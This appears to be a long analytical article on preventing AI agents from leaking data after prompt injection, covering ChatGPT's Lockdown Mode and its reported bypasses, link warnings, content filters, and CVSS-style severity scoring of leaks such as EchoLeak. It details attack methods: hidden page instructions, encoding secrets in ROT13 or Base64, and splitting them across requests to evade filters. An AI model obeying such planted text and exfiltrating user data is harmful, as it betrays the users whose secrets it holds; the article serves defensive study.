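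With Lockdown Mode on, Dana could still ask ChatGPT to compare hotels near the trade fair. ChatGPT would read a cached copy of the page, if there was one, so the prices might be old. It could not check tonight's prices or book a room. The white paragraph would still be in the copy and could distort the summary, but any request ChatGPT made because of it would not reach the attacker's server.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, the mode removes most of what makes ChatGPT's agent and research features useful. That is a heavy loss for someone who uses ChatGPT mainly to research and act on the web, but someone who mostly uploads contracts and asks questions about them loses very little. OpenAI recommends the mode for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organizations, and says most users don't need it.

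Willison (2026) welcomed Lockdown Mode because it uses fixed rules and does not depend on an AI model that an attacker could also deceive. But Willison infers from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly stop a determined attacker. OpenAI has changed how it describes prompt injection. In June, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more*, OpenAI wrote in its FAQ that prompt injection "is not currently a major risk". In the December version, OpenAI calls it "a known security risk" for AI systems that process untrusted content.

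### Connected apps and other gaps

ChatGPT can also send data through connected apps, such as a mailbox or a project tracker. For personal accounts and small businesses, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services, and actions that change something in them, when these conflict with its protections. In company-managed workspaces, administrators decide which apps and actions remain available, and OpenAI's help page ranks the risks for them.

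| Risk | App action | OpenAI's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| High | Reading or writing through an untrusted app | Administrators should enable only apps they trust |
| High | Writing through a trusted app when outsiders might see the result | An attacker may be able to observe the change |
| Medium | Writing through a trusted app when only trusted people can see the result | The action still changes something, so it is riskier than reading |
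| Medium | Reading through a trusted app | It changes nothing, but can supply sensitive data for a leak |
| Medium | Searching an index that an administrator manages | It needs fewer outside requests, but can still expose sensitive data |

The page lists no app action as low-risk. The ranking of a write action depends on who can see the result, and an administrator can't always know that. Dana's firm might let ChatGPT post notes in a project workspace that only employees can read. If a colleague later invites a subcontractor, posting there moves from medium to high risk without any change in ChatGPT's settings.

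Lockdown Mode also doesn't affect network access in Codex, so a developer who has given Codex unrestricted internet access keeps it even when the mode is on in ChatGPT. Personal users can turn the mode off for a single chat, so they don't have to give up live browsing everywhere, but they have to judge which chats are safe.

OpenAI warns that data could still leak through enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features and new techniques. In November 2026 the security company Check Point disclosed a leak through a feature the mode left on. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) explains that ChatGPT can show a working preview of a web page inside a conversation. The preview runs in a sandbox and, according to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*, asked for the user's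 approval before contacting outside services. But the sandbox let a page open a popup window, and the restrictions did not apply to the popup. In the desktop app, the attack could steal chat data without a click. OpenAI fixed the flaw on September 18.

The public-address check has the same coverage problem, because it protects only the features that call it. Rehberger worries that some OpenAI developers may not know they should use it. The early `url_safe` check did not cover the mobile apps, and ShadowLeak used a browsing tool to which the check did not seem to apply. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reports that data could also leave the supposedly isolated environment where ChatGPT runs code. A single malicious prompt could leak the user's messages and uploaded files this way.

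### Whether users can judge a warning

When an address is not in the index and the agent has no substitute, the user decides whether to open it. OpenAI shows a warning that the link is not verified and might share data from the conversation with another site. The warning includes the address and options to copy or open it.

Dana might well notice 412000 at the end of an address. She would be much less likely to notice it in Base64, a common encoding that the ShadowLeak email used, because the number becomes `NDEyMDAw` and many harmless addresses contain strings like that. If an attack sends the data one character per address, no single address reveals anything, however carefully she reads it.

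She also can't infer much from seeing the warning. It would appear for the attacker's link, but also for a booking site's results page and for the architect's private link to a set of drawings. The explanation next to the link comes from a model that may already be following the attacker's instructions. The model could write that she needs the link to see the current room prices she asked for.

OpenAI argues against strict domain lists because frequent warnings teach people to ignore them. That applies equally to warnings from the public-address check, so the check is an improvement only if it produces fewer warnings than a domain list would. OpenAI's post does not report how often users see the warning or open the link anyway, so it is hard to know how much protection the warning adds.

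Sending the agent to a different website avoids the problem because Dana then has nothing to decide. This should work for a hotel comparison, since many sites describe the same hotels, but it can't work for the architect's drawings, which exist at only one address.

Users can judge a request more easily when it describes an action they understand. If the assistant asks to email the school bid to an unfamiliar recipient, Dana can compare that with what she asked for. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* recommends OpenAI's "Always ask" setting, which requires approval before a connected app performs an action. The setting is most useful for rare, consequential actions.

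OpenAI also puts an "Elevated Risk" label on certain features, including internet access in Codex. Users see the label when they decide whether to turn the feature on, when they have time to think but no particular request to examine. The label can therefore help them decide whether they need the feature, but not whether a later link is safe.

Even an imperfect warning gives the user a chance to stop a leak, but some products don't offer one. *Takedown* (2025) compared the page-fetching tools of several coding agents and found that one required no approval, so an attacker could use it to send out anything in the agent's context window, including the files the programmer had open. The link previews that PromptArmor described load without a click, so there is no chance to warn the user first.

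## Inspecting the content of outbound requests

*Content inspection*, which security companies usually sell as *data loss prevention* (DLP), checks outbound requests and blocks any that contain protected data. Unlike a destination rule, it can stop leaks to a destination that has to stay open, such as a booking site. But it works only if the filter recognizes the secret in the outgoing bytes, and a model can write the same secret in many forms.

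### Secrets sent to a permitted destination

*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) tested a coding agent that had to upload reports to an approved service. The agent ran in a sandbox with no network access, and in some configurations a program outside the sandbox sent the agent's approved requests. The attack was a planted instruction to send a file of secrets to the same service.

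With the sandbox alone, no attack did harm, but the agent completed only 12 of 24 harmless runs in the larger set of tasks because the other 12 needed an upload. When the outside program sent approved requests, the uploads worked again, but secrets also leaked through those requests. The researchers conclude that "destination authorization is not payload authorization".

A content filter, added next, recorded every line of at least eight characters in the secret files, except comments, and blocked any upload containing one of those lines. It allowed all the harmless uploads but missed two attacks. Each line in such a file typically holds a setting's name followed by its value, and these attacks sent only the value, so they didn't match any recorded line.

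A filter also has to read the request before it is encrypted. This is easy in the tool wrapper, which receives the model's tool call as plain text, but harder when the agent runs other programs that encrypt their own traffic. *Connection Escrow* (2026) describes a system that reads the text inside such a program just before encryption and holds the encrypted data until a model has approved it. The system refuses the connection if it can't read the text. Every write requires a model call, which would slow down a busy agent.

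### Exact values, formats and keywords

The simplest filter searches each request for secrets from a list. This *exact matching* suits a company's own access keys, which the company can list in advance.

Format rules can find keys that nobody has listed, because many providers issue keys with a recognizable prefix and length. *SecretSifter* (2026), a scanner for live web traffic, has 134 such rules. Another 52 rules cover less distinctive keys and also require the provider's name nearby.

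Keyword rules look for a telltale name, such as "password", next to a value and ignore the value itself. According to the documentation of *detect-secrets*, a source code scanner, this helps catch passwords that don't look like secrets. It also causes false alarms. *SantaCoder* (2023), a paper on a code-writing model, reports turning off keyword detectors when cleaning training data because they flagged the ordinary word "password".

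Developers should be careful about reusing rules written for source code. Mishra (2026), in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, placed generated keys in different surroundings and checked whether three scanners still found them. Gitleaks, a widely used scanner, missed six of the nine key types it normally detects when an ampersand followed the key. Its rules for those types accept only certain characters after the key, such as a quotation mark or a space. Ampersands separate values in web addresses, so these rules would miss many keys there, where an agent is likely to leak them.

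### Entropy thresholds

Random keys tend to use many different characters about equally often, while ordinary words repeat a few. *Shannon entropy* measures this. If *pᵢ* is the share of the string that consists of character *i*, the entropy in bits per character is

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

For example, half the characters in `412000` are zeros, and 4, 1 and 2 each make up one sixth. The zeros contribute ½ × log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits, and the other three digits contribute 3 × ⅙ × log₂ 6 ≈ 1.29 bits. The total is about 1.79 bits per character.

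A filter flags strings that score above a chosen threshold. Gitleaks uses 3.5 for secrets with no known format, so it would not flag Dana's bid. It would not flag the bid in Base64 either, because `NDEyMDAw` scores only 2.75. A string of *n* characters scores at most log₂ *n*, when all its characters differ. A filter with a threshold of 3.5 therefore never flags a string of 11 characters or fewer, which includes all six-digit prices and many passwords.

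The alphabet also limits the score. Hexadecimal has only 16 symbols, so a hexadecimal key can never score above 4.0, however long it is. For this reason, detect-secrets has separate default thresholds, 3.0 for hexadecimal strings and 4.5 for Base64.

Entropy has one advantage over exact matching. It depends only on how often each character occurs, so reversing a key or consistently replacing each letter with another leaves the score unchanged.

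The main drawback is that many harmless strings look random. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) lists hashed file names and encoded resources among the common false alarms in website code. The SantaCoder developers found that entropy detectors sometimes flagged even readable file paths and web addresses. *Rare Not Random*, a post by the maintainer of the Betterleaks scanner, tested an entropy threshold of 3.5 on labeled strings from real code. The threshold caught 70.4% of the secrets, but only 21.1% of the strings it flagged were secrets.

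The post proposes replacing entropy with *token efficiency*, the number of characters in a string divided by the number of tokens a language model's tokenizer splits it into. Random keys score low because they break into many short tokens, while common words become a few long ones. A cutoff of 2.5 caught 98.6% of the secrets, and 57.3% of the flagged strings were real secrets. The tests covered strings that other rules had already picked out of source code, so the rates could be quite different for an agent's web requests. Token efficiency also does badly on passphrases because they consist of ordinary words.

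### Decoding before matching

A filter can reverse common encodings before it searches for a secret. Betterleaks handles secrets encoded two or three times, according to Help Net Security's *Betterleaks*. Rahman and Kim tested how well this works against an attacker who chooses the encoding.

They used one of the reframed attacks that had worked well on GPT-4o and asked the model to write the fake token in different forms. Their first filter searched for the exact token in requests to any server other than the trusted one. The second removed separators and decoded Base64, hexadecimal and reversed text before searching. They then tried three encodings that the second filter was not designed to decode. The table shows how often the token leaked in 20 trials of each form.

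| Form of the token | No filter | Exact matching | Decoding first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Reversed | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Hexadecimal | 75% | 75% | 0% |
| Base64 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Hyphens between characters | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Spaces between characters | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| *Average of these six* | *56.7%* | *50.0%* | *0%* |
| ROT13 (each letter moved 13 places) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
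| Caesar shift (each letter moved 3 places) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Base32 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Exact matching stopped only the unchanged token, which accounts for the whole drop from 56.7% to 50.0%. The second filter stopped all six forms the researchers had anticipated, but the ROT13-encoded token got through every time.

The token did not leak through the Caesar shift or Base32 even without the filter, so the zeros for those encodings are not evidence that the filter works. When asked directly to encode the token, GPT-4o produced the Caesar shift correctly every time, so a better-worded attack might have worked. It failed at Base32 in all ten attempts, but a more capable model might succeed.

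A developer could add ROT13 to the filter in a few minutes, but the attacker can then invent another code, which the defender would have to guess in advance. The planted text only has to explain the code well enough for the model to follow it. Encoded leaks can be missed even in experiments. In a separate 72-run study by Singh and Srinivasa, the detector that decided whether an attack had succeeded missed three disclosures, which the researchers found only by decoding the data afterwards.

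Encoding a secret hides it in the outgoing request but does not hide the instruction in the incoming page. Rahman and Kim's separate page-checking model flagged all 30 pages that used ROT13, the Caesar shift or Base32. An attacker would have to get past that check as well.

### Splitting the secret

An attacker can also send a secret in pieces, so that no single request contains enough of it to match. In half of the Silent Egress experiment's 480 runs, the planted command told the agent to split the secret into four fragments, send each in a separate request, and number them so that the attacker could reassemble them.

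The researchers measured leakage with *Leak@k*, the share of runs in which sensitive data appears in at least one of the first *k* outbound requests. Leak@1 was 0.967 when the agent was meant to send the secret whole, but 0.263 when it was meant to split it. A filter that checks only the first request would therefore have had sensitive data to detect in about a quarter of the split attacks.

Splitting the secret also made the attack less reliable. The agent contacted the attacker's server in 238 of 240 runs with the whole secret and in 185 of 240 with the split one, so the share of runs with no contact rose from under 1% to 23%. The researchers think the longer instructions were harder for the small model to follow. Splitting probably reduced the attack's success by more than these counts show, because some of the 185 runs may have delivered only part of the secret. The paper defines a completion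 rate that would measure this but does not report it.

The Leak@k figures are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, the paper gives a Leak@3 of 0.158 for split attacks, lower than the Leak@1 of 0.263, which is impossible under the definition because the first three requests include the first. Second, the definition counts any fragment as sensitive data, so a low Leak@1 should mean that the first request usually carried no fragment. If the software instead failed to recognize short fragments, the low figure reflects how well they were hidden. The researchers also never ran the split attack against their content filters, so they did not directly test whether it could evade them.

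A filter can search for pieces of a key, but short pieces also turn up by coincidence. Suppose a key has 20 characters, and both the key and the outgoing text are drawn at random from a set of 64 characters. About one in 5,000 requests of 200 characters would contain a four-character piece of the key, but about 60% would contain a two-character piece. The filter could reasonably search for four-character pieces, but the attacker could then send two characters at a time.

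Linking the requests in a session makes such slow leaks easier to detect. In *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, Chauhan and Revankar (2026) trained a model to estimate how many bits each of an agent's answers reveals about the secrets in its context window. Their monitor adds up the estimates and blocks the conversation when the total reaches a budget, which they set at 10 bits. They tested it on 50 synthetic conversations of 20 turns, each with four to eight small leaks. The monitor caught 90% of these conversations and blocked no harmless ones. A safety classifier that judged each turn separately caught 12%, and exact matching caught none.

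The estimate for one turn can't exceed about 4.1 bits, so the monitor can't reach its budget before the third turn. The conversations it missed leaked early and ended before the total reached the budget. An attacker could also reset the count by starting a new session, unless the system stores it between sessions. The prototype reads the agent's answers but not the arguments of its tool calls, so it would not have seen the address that carried Dana's bid. Chauhan and Revankar recommend extending the same accounting to tool calls.

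### The keyword and entropy filter results

The Silent Egress experiment also tested two content filters on the unsplit attack. The keyword filter blocked any address containing strings such as `api_key`, `secret`, `token` or `auth`. The entropy filter blocked any address containing a value longer than 10 characters with an entropy above 4.0. Each row of the table covers 30 runs, and the first two rows repeat earlier results for comparison.

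| Defense | Agent tried to send data | Data left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |
| Keyword filter | 23.3% | 0% |
| Entropy filter | 0% | 0% |

The middle column makes it doubtful that the zeros in the last column show complete success for both filters. A filter that checks the model's request can't affect the model's decision to make it. As expected, the agent tried to send the data in every run with the allowlist, but it tried in only 7 of 30 runs with the keyword filter and in none with the entropy filter.

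The researchers suggest that the keyword filter triggered so rarely because the model sometimes encoded the secret. But the filter would have let an encoded secret through, and the researchers' server received nothing. For the entropy filter, they suggest that the model avoids random-looking values when such monitoring is active. That would require the model to have information about the filter, but the paper describes only a rule for blocking addresses and no notice to the model. An error message could have revealed the filter, but only after a first attempt.

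Something else probably differed between the runs. The software may have counted attempts differently when a filter was on, or applied the filter to the web page before the model read it. The published results don't show whether either happened.

The evidence for the keyword filter is therefore only seven blocked requests, which is consistent with a true blocking rate as low as 65%. The entropy filter had no requests to block, so the test provides no evidence about it. There is also reason to doubt the entropy filter, because it would have let through the paper's example key, `SECRET_API_KEY_12345`, which has an entropy of about 3.85.

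Thirty runs are enough to detect a large difference. The 95% confidence interval for 7 of 30 is 12% to 41%, while the interval for 30 of 30 starts at 89%, so chance does not explain the drop in attempts. But zero leaks in 30 runs doesn't show that a defense never fails, because that result is consistent with a true leak rate of up to 11%. A defense that leaks 5% of the time would show no leaks in about one in five such tests.

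### False alarms when the secret is ordinary prose

Most of these tests used a key or token that would never appear in harmless text, so exact matching produces almost no false alarms. Rahman and Kim acknowledge that, almost by definition, their setup could not produce any. They leave the harder case, a secret made of ordinary words, to future work.

Dana's bid is closer to that harder case. The model could write it as "412k" or "a little over four hundred thousand", and exact matching would miss both. The same number could also appear in a harmless request, perhaps as a city's population. If her firm protected 1,000 different six-digit prices, about one in 900 random six-digit numbers would match one.

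Some private facts have no fixed wording. In *ToolMinimize*, Li and Xu (2026) give the example of an agent that is asked for the weather forecast near an oncologist's office and sends the weather service the full name and address of a cancer hospital. Tools that search for patterns such as phone numbers would not recognize the hospital's name as medical information, although it suggests a diagnosis. Li and Xu built a classifier that also uses lists of sensitive places and professions. It detected 70% of the location data but only 43% of direct identifiers such as names and phone numbers. Adding an optional language-processing tool raised detection of direct identifiers to 74%.

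A broader rule would catch more leaks but also block more legitimate requests. As the paper describes it, the keyword filter in the Silent Egress experiment would block any address containing "author", because that word contains `auth`. If a filter for Dana's mail blocked everything that mentioned the school project, she could hardly use the assistant for that project.

Real leaks are also rare, so even a filter with a low false-alarm rate can flag far more harmless requests than leaks. Suppose one request in 10,000 is a leak, and a filter catches 90% of leaks but also flags 1% of harmless requests. Among 10,000 requests, it would raise about 100 false alarms for roughly one real leak.

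### Where inspection helps

Content inspection is better suited to accidental leaks, because nobody is trying to disguise the data. Li and Xu gave three older models 20 everyday tasks with no attacker involved, and 81% to 88% of the tool calls contained private details that the tool did not need. Instructing the models to protect privacy reduced this to between 36% and 76%. Li and Xu's software rewrites a call instead of blocking it, for example replacing a hospital's address with "New York, NY". In a test on 307 calls, it lowered their measure of privacy exposure by 81% to 92%, and the rewritten calls still contained what the tools needed.

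Inspection is also useful for logging, since a false alarm in a log does not interrupt anyone's work. A record of what each request carried can help a company find out later which data left and whose it was. The log itself then contains sensitive data, so the company has to protect it too.

*Honeytokens*, fake credentials planted to detect theft, make such alerts more reliable because no legitimate request should contain one. If the context window holds one real key and nine convincing fakes, an attacker who picks one at random will pick a fake nine times out of ten. Chauhan and Revankar point out that this fails if the attacker can tell which key is real, for example because the surrounding text describes what it gives access to. Encoding can also hide a honeytoken from the filter.

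When a destination has to stay open, the developer can sometimes allow only approved content through instead of searching requests for secrets. Singh and Srinivasa tried this with the status report. A rule that accepted only the exact approved text blocked both attack runs, but it also rejected both harmless reports that differed in formatting. A second version that ignored formatting differences accepted both harmless reports and still blocked both attacks. The samples are tiny, but the approach has a clear advantage over searching for secrets, because the filter rejects data in an unfamiliar encoding when it doesn't match the approved text.

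Dana's hotel search could work in a similar way, with the filter accepting only a city from a list, two dates and a number of guests. The attacker could still make the model encode part of the bid in the dates, but a whole email wouldn't fit. A message to a supplier has no fixed format, so the filter would again have to recognize the secret in ordinary prose. For such messages, taint tracking is stronger where the developer can use it, because it doesn't need to recognize the data.

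## Scoring the severity of an agent leak

When somebody reports a leak that got past the filters, the vendor has to judge how serious it is compared with every other flaw awaiting repair. Most vendors use CVSS for this. Microsoft gave EchoLeak, the Copilot leak that began with one email, a score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gave it 7.5 using the same formula.

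### What CVSS measures

FIRST, the US nonprofit that owns CVSS, designed it to compare vulnerabilities by severity, which covers how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw and how much damage follows. Risk also depends on how likely an attack is and what the victim could lose. CVSS leaves out the number of customers affected and the money lost in a breach, and FIRST's user guide warns against using the score alone to assess risk.

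Two Copilot leaks received the same severity score but different estimates of how likely attackers are to exploit them. In October 2025 Microsoft disclosed CVE-2025-59252 and rated it 9.3, the same as EchoLeak. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists 0.5% for the October leak, while GCVE (2025), a public database that copies the official records, lists 7.2% for EchoLeak in November 2026. The 7.2% is hard to interpret because Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak on its own servers 18 months earlier, so attackers had no vulnerable copy to exploit.

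### The version 3.1 formula

A *base score* describes the flaw itself, before any adjustment for time or a particular customer. In CVSS 3.1, it depends on eight ratings, most of which have a numerical value.

| Metric | What the scorer rates | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How close the attacker has to be | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.2 |
| Attack complexity | Whether success depends on conditions the attacker can't control | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
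| Privileges required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction | Whether another person has to take part | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope | Whether the damage crosses a security boundary | Unchanged, changed |
| Confidentiality, integrity and availability (three metrics) | How much the attacker can read, alter or disable | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

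If the scope changes, the values for low and high privileges rise to 0.68 and 0.5. The calculation, which NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* also sets out, combines the ratings as follows:

- Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges × user interaction
- ISS (the impact sub-score) = 1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)
- Impact, if the scope is unchanged = 6.42 × ISS
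- Impact, if the scope is changed = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)¹⁵

The base score is the sum of exploitability and impact, rounded up to one decimal place. If the scope has changed, the scorer multiplies the sum by 1.08 before rounding. The maximum is 10, and a flaw with no impact scores 0. Scores from 4.0 count as medium, from 7.0 as high and from 9.0 as critical.

FIRST's working group chose the constants by sorting combinations of ratings into severity levels and then adjusting the formula to match, rather than deriving them from a deeper theory. It accepted errors of up to half a point. According to FIRST, a combination the group considered "high" can score from 6.6 to 9.3.

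### What version 4.0 changed

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) revised several metrics that matter for agents:

- The scope metric is gone. Scorers now rate damage to the vulnerable system and damage to other systems separately.
- Attack complexity covers only the defenses an attacker has to get around. A new metric, attack requirements, covers other conditions, such as timing.
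- User interaction can be passive, when the victim simply uses the product, or active, when the victim takes a specific, deliberate step.
- A free account that anyone can create does not count as a privilege. An attacker who plants instructions in a public GitHub issue therefore needs no privileges.

Version 4.0 also replaces the formula with a lookup table based on experts' rankings. Adoption has been slow. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) found that 3.1 was still the most widely used version. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the EchoLeak entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists the version 4.0 score as "pending analysis".

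### The two EchoLeak scores

In the official records, Microsoft and the NVD both rate EchoLeak as exploitable over a network, with low complexity, no privileges required and no user interaction. They also agree on high confidentiality impact and no availability impact, but disagree on scope and integrity. The last column of the table shows the NVD's ratings, except that the victim has to click something.

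| Step | Microsoft | NVD | NVD, with one click |
|---|---|---|---|
| User interaction | None | None | Required |
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality | High | High | High |
| Integrity | Low | None | None |
| Exploitability | 3.887 | 3.887 | 2.835 |
| ISS | 0.657 | 0.560 | 0.560 |
| Impact | 4.717 | 3.595 | 3.595 |
| Sum | 8.604 | 7.482 | 6.430 |
| Sum × 1.08 | 9.293 | Does not apply | Does not apply |
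| Base score | 9.3 (critical) | 7.5 (high) | 6.5 (medium) |

The exploitability score for the first two columns is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85. Microsoft's impact sub-score (ISS) is 1 − 0.44 × 0.78, because Microsoft rates the confidentiality impact as high and the integrity impact as low.

Either disagreement alone would raise the NVD's 7.5 by about a point, to 8.6 for a change of scope or 8.2 for low integrity impact. Microsoft's 9.3 is also at the top of the range that FIRST accepts for a flaw its experts would call high, so the difference between the labels "critical" and "high" means less than it seems to.

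Microsoft added three ratings that can change over time: no proven exploit code, an official fix and a confirmed report. Multiplying the base score of 9.3 by their values of 0.91, 0.95 and 1 gives 8.1 after rounding up. The first rating is debatable, since Aim Labs had demonstrated the attack. Rating the exploit as a proof of concept would give 8.4.

### Whether obeying hostile text crosses a boundary

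In CVSS 3.1, the scope changes when a flaw in one component damages something under a different *security authority*, which FIRST defines as a mechanism that sets and enforces access rules, such as an operating system or a sandbox. A language model hardly qualifies, because its system prompt may tell it to ignore instructions from outsiders, but nothing enforces that. When Copilot followed the instructions in the attacker's email, it did something Microsoft had wanted to prevent, but this alone does not change the scope.

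The scorer has to determine who controls access to the stolen data. Copilot already had permission to read the employee's mail, and Microsoft ran both services, which supports the NVD's rating. FIRST's rules also support Microsoft's rating, because a database shares an application's scope if it serves only that application, and an employee's mailbox serves other programs too. Neither organization explains its choice in the records.

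The score can depend arbitrarily on who supplies Dana's assistant, even though the attacker learns the same bid either way. If one company sells the assistant and another runs her mailbox, the scope changes and the leak scores 8.6. If her mail provider builds the same assistant into its own service, a scorer could defend 7.5.

Under CVSS 4.0, the scorer still has to decide whether the mailbox and the assistant form one system, but readers can at least see from the ratings where the scorer counted the damage.

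Microsoft rated the integrity impact above none, presumably because it counted the image that the attacker added to Copilot's answer as altered data. The NVD's rating of none fits the official description of the flaw, which mentions only disclosure.

FIRST also tells scorers to count only what an attacker gains from the flaw. If Dana herself tricked the assistant into repeating the bid, the score would be 0 because she is already entitled to read it, but if an outsider did the same, the score could be 7.5 or more.

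### Whether a routine question counts as interaction

EchoLeak did nothing until an employee asked Copilot a question that made it retrieve the attacker's email. CVSS 3.1 requires scorers to consider whether a user other than the attacker must "participate in some manner". On a literal reading, the employee's question counts, which would lower Microsoft's score to 8.2 and the NVD's to 6.5.

The opposing argument is that employees buy Copilot to ask it questions, so the attacker only has to wait for one to do so. The employee never opens the email or makes an unusual decision. Microsoft and the NVD evidently accepted a similar argument. It makes sense as a judgment about danger but is hard to reconcile with the metric's wording.

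Passive interaction in version 4.0 fits EchoLeak much better. SearchLeak, the later Copilot attack that began with a click on a link, is closer to active interaction, because FIRST's examples of active interaction include submitting a specific string to a web application. An attack through a new customer record involves no interaction if the agent processes records automatically, but passive interaction if an employee first has to ask the agent to go through them. The same flaw can therefore deserve different ratings at two companies, depending on how much of this work each has automated.

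### When the damage depends on connected data

A vendor can't know what each customer will connect to an assistant. FIRST tells scorers to assume the reasonable worst case, including any specific configuration the attack needs. The vendor of Dana's assistant should therefore assume it is connected to a mailbox containing confidential prices, even if most customers connect nothing sensitive.

Customers can then calculate an *environmental score* for their own situation. Starting from the NVD's ratings for EchoLeak, a hospital that considers confidentiality especially important would multiply the confidentiality value by 1.5 and get a score of 9.3. A company that considers it unimportant would halve the value and get 5.7. A customer whose assistant can read only public documents could set the confidentiality impact to none and get 0.

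These adjustments suit agents well, but someone has to make them and keep them current. FIRST notes that vendors typically publish only the base score. If a colleague connects the payroll system to Dana's assistant, the old environmental score is wrong even though the software hasn't changed.

The size of a leak is also an imperfect guide to its impact, since six digits were enough to reveal Dana's bid. An attack that spells out data one character at a time may deserve a low confidentiality rating because the attacker obtains so little, and with the NVD's other ratings that gives a score of 5.3. But FIRST allows a high rating if a small amount of data, such as an administrator's password, does serious harm.

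### Attacks that work only some of the time

A conventional exploit often works every time or not at all, while a planted instruction may work in only some attempts. Even at a 30% success rate, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of succeeding at least once.

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | At least one success in 100 attempts |
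|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | Almost 100% |
| 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% |

Real attempts are not fully independent, as the results for Claude Opus 4.6 showed, so repetition may help an attacker less than these figures suggest. But an attacker can also vary the wording or send the email to more people, so a low success rate per attempt is reassuring only if something limits the number of attempts.

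CVSS 3.1 rates attack complexity as low if the attacker "can expect repeatable success" and as high if success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. A prompt injection that works 30% of the time fits neither definition well. Rating the complexity of EchoLeak as high instead of low would lower its NVD score from 7.5 to 5.9.

In CVSS 4.0, the number of attempts does not affect attack complexity. A scorer could use the attack requirements metric, which covers flaws that an attacker may have to try several times to exploit. But that metric has only two values, so a vendor could cut an attack's success rate from 30% to 3% without changing the base score.

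CVSS 4.0 rates attack complexity as high if the attacker has to get around built-in protections. That suggests a high rating for EchoLeak, whose discoverers had to get past a classifier, a link filter and an image policy, although a case could be made for a low rating because the finished attack needed no adjustment for each victim. Higher complexity lowers the score, so a vendor could reduce a flaw's official severity by pointing to filters that failed to stop it.

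### Scores designed for agents

OWASP is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) and released version 0.8 on March 19, 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). AIVSS starts from the CVSS 4.0 base score. According to the security company Spektion, it combines this score with an agentic risk score, a multiplier for current threats and a factor for protections already in place.

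The agentic risk score comes from ten factors that can make a flaw worse in an agent. *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)* describes one of them, *non-determinism*, as whether the flaw appears inconsistently, which makes it harder to detect. An attack that works 30% of the time could score higher under AIVSS because its unreliability makes it harder to reproduce and fix, but lower under CVSS because it is also harder to carry out.

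OWASP's own document includes a caveat about ordinal scales. Ratings such as 0, 1 and 2 rank cases, but adding them treats the steps between them as equal, when the step from 0 to 1 may matter far more than the step from 1 to 2.

Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *SkillVetBench*, proposed a simpler score for *skills*, add-ons that give an agent new instructions and tools. Their Skill Agentic Risk Score (SARS) rates five properties from 0 to 3:

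SARS = (2 × *IFR* + 1.5 × *DG* + 1.5 × *AI* + 2 × *BR* + 2 × *CA*) / 2.7

Here *IFR* rates how easily outside text can redirect the skill, *DG* how sensitive its data is, and *AI* how hard its actions are to undo. *BR* rates how far harm can spread, and *CA* how much more dangerous the skill becomes when combined with others. The divisor puts the result on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers chose the weights themselves and did not fit them to data.

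Dana's assistant might get 3 for redirection, 2 for sensitive data, 0 for irreversibility, 0 for spread and 2 for combinations, a total of 4.8. The irreversibility score is 0 because the rubric treats page requests as read-only actions with no side effects. This is a problem because a page request sent the bid to the attacker, and that disclosure can't be undone.

A single judgment can change the severity rating, as the researchers' own example shows. They give a mailbox-cleaning skill 1 for spread because any harm stays within one user's mailbox, and the result is 7.2, or high. But their rubric assigns 0 to harm that affects only one user, which would lower the result to 6.5, or medium.

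### SSVC

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses a decision tree instead of adding up ratings, so the answers to a few questions lead to an action. In the version used by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, analysts consider whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, and whether it gives them partial or total control. Analysts also consider how much the affected system matters to the organization's work and to the public. The outcome ranges from tracking the flaw to acting on it immediately.

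CISA publishes answers to the first three SSVC questions. For EchoLeak, it lists no known exploitation, an automatable attack, and total technical impact. For the October Copilot leak, GCVE lists the same answers, except that the attack is not automatable. SSVC therefore separates two flaws with identical CVSS ratings, which matters to defenders because an attacker can send an automated attack to thousands of mailboxes.

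SSVC still depends on judgment. The change history in Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that CISA first rated EchoLeak's technical impact as partial, then changed it to total within three days. The tree separates the flaw from the organization's circumstances, but the customer still has to find out what an assistant can read before answering the question about its importance.

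### How far scores diverge

Hossain and colleagues had a language model rate 78 malicious skills and 22 harmless ones. Skills that exposed data averaged 1.84 on CVSS 4.0, the lowest of the seven malicious categories, compared with 4.16 for command injection. The data-exposing skills' average ratings on the five agentic properties give a SARS of about 5.1. The researchers conclude that CVSS misses dangers in a skill's instructions because it has no metric for how easily text can redirect an agent.

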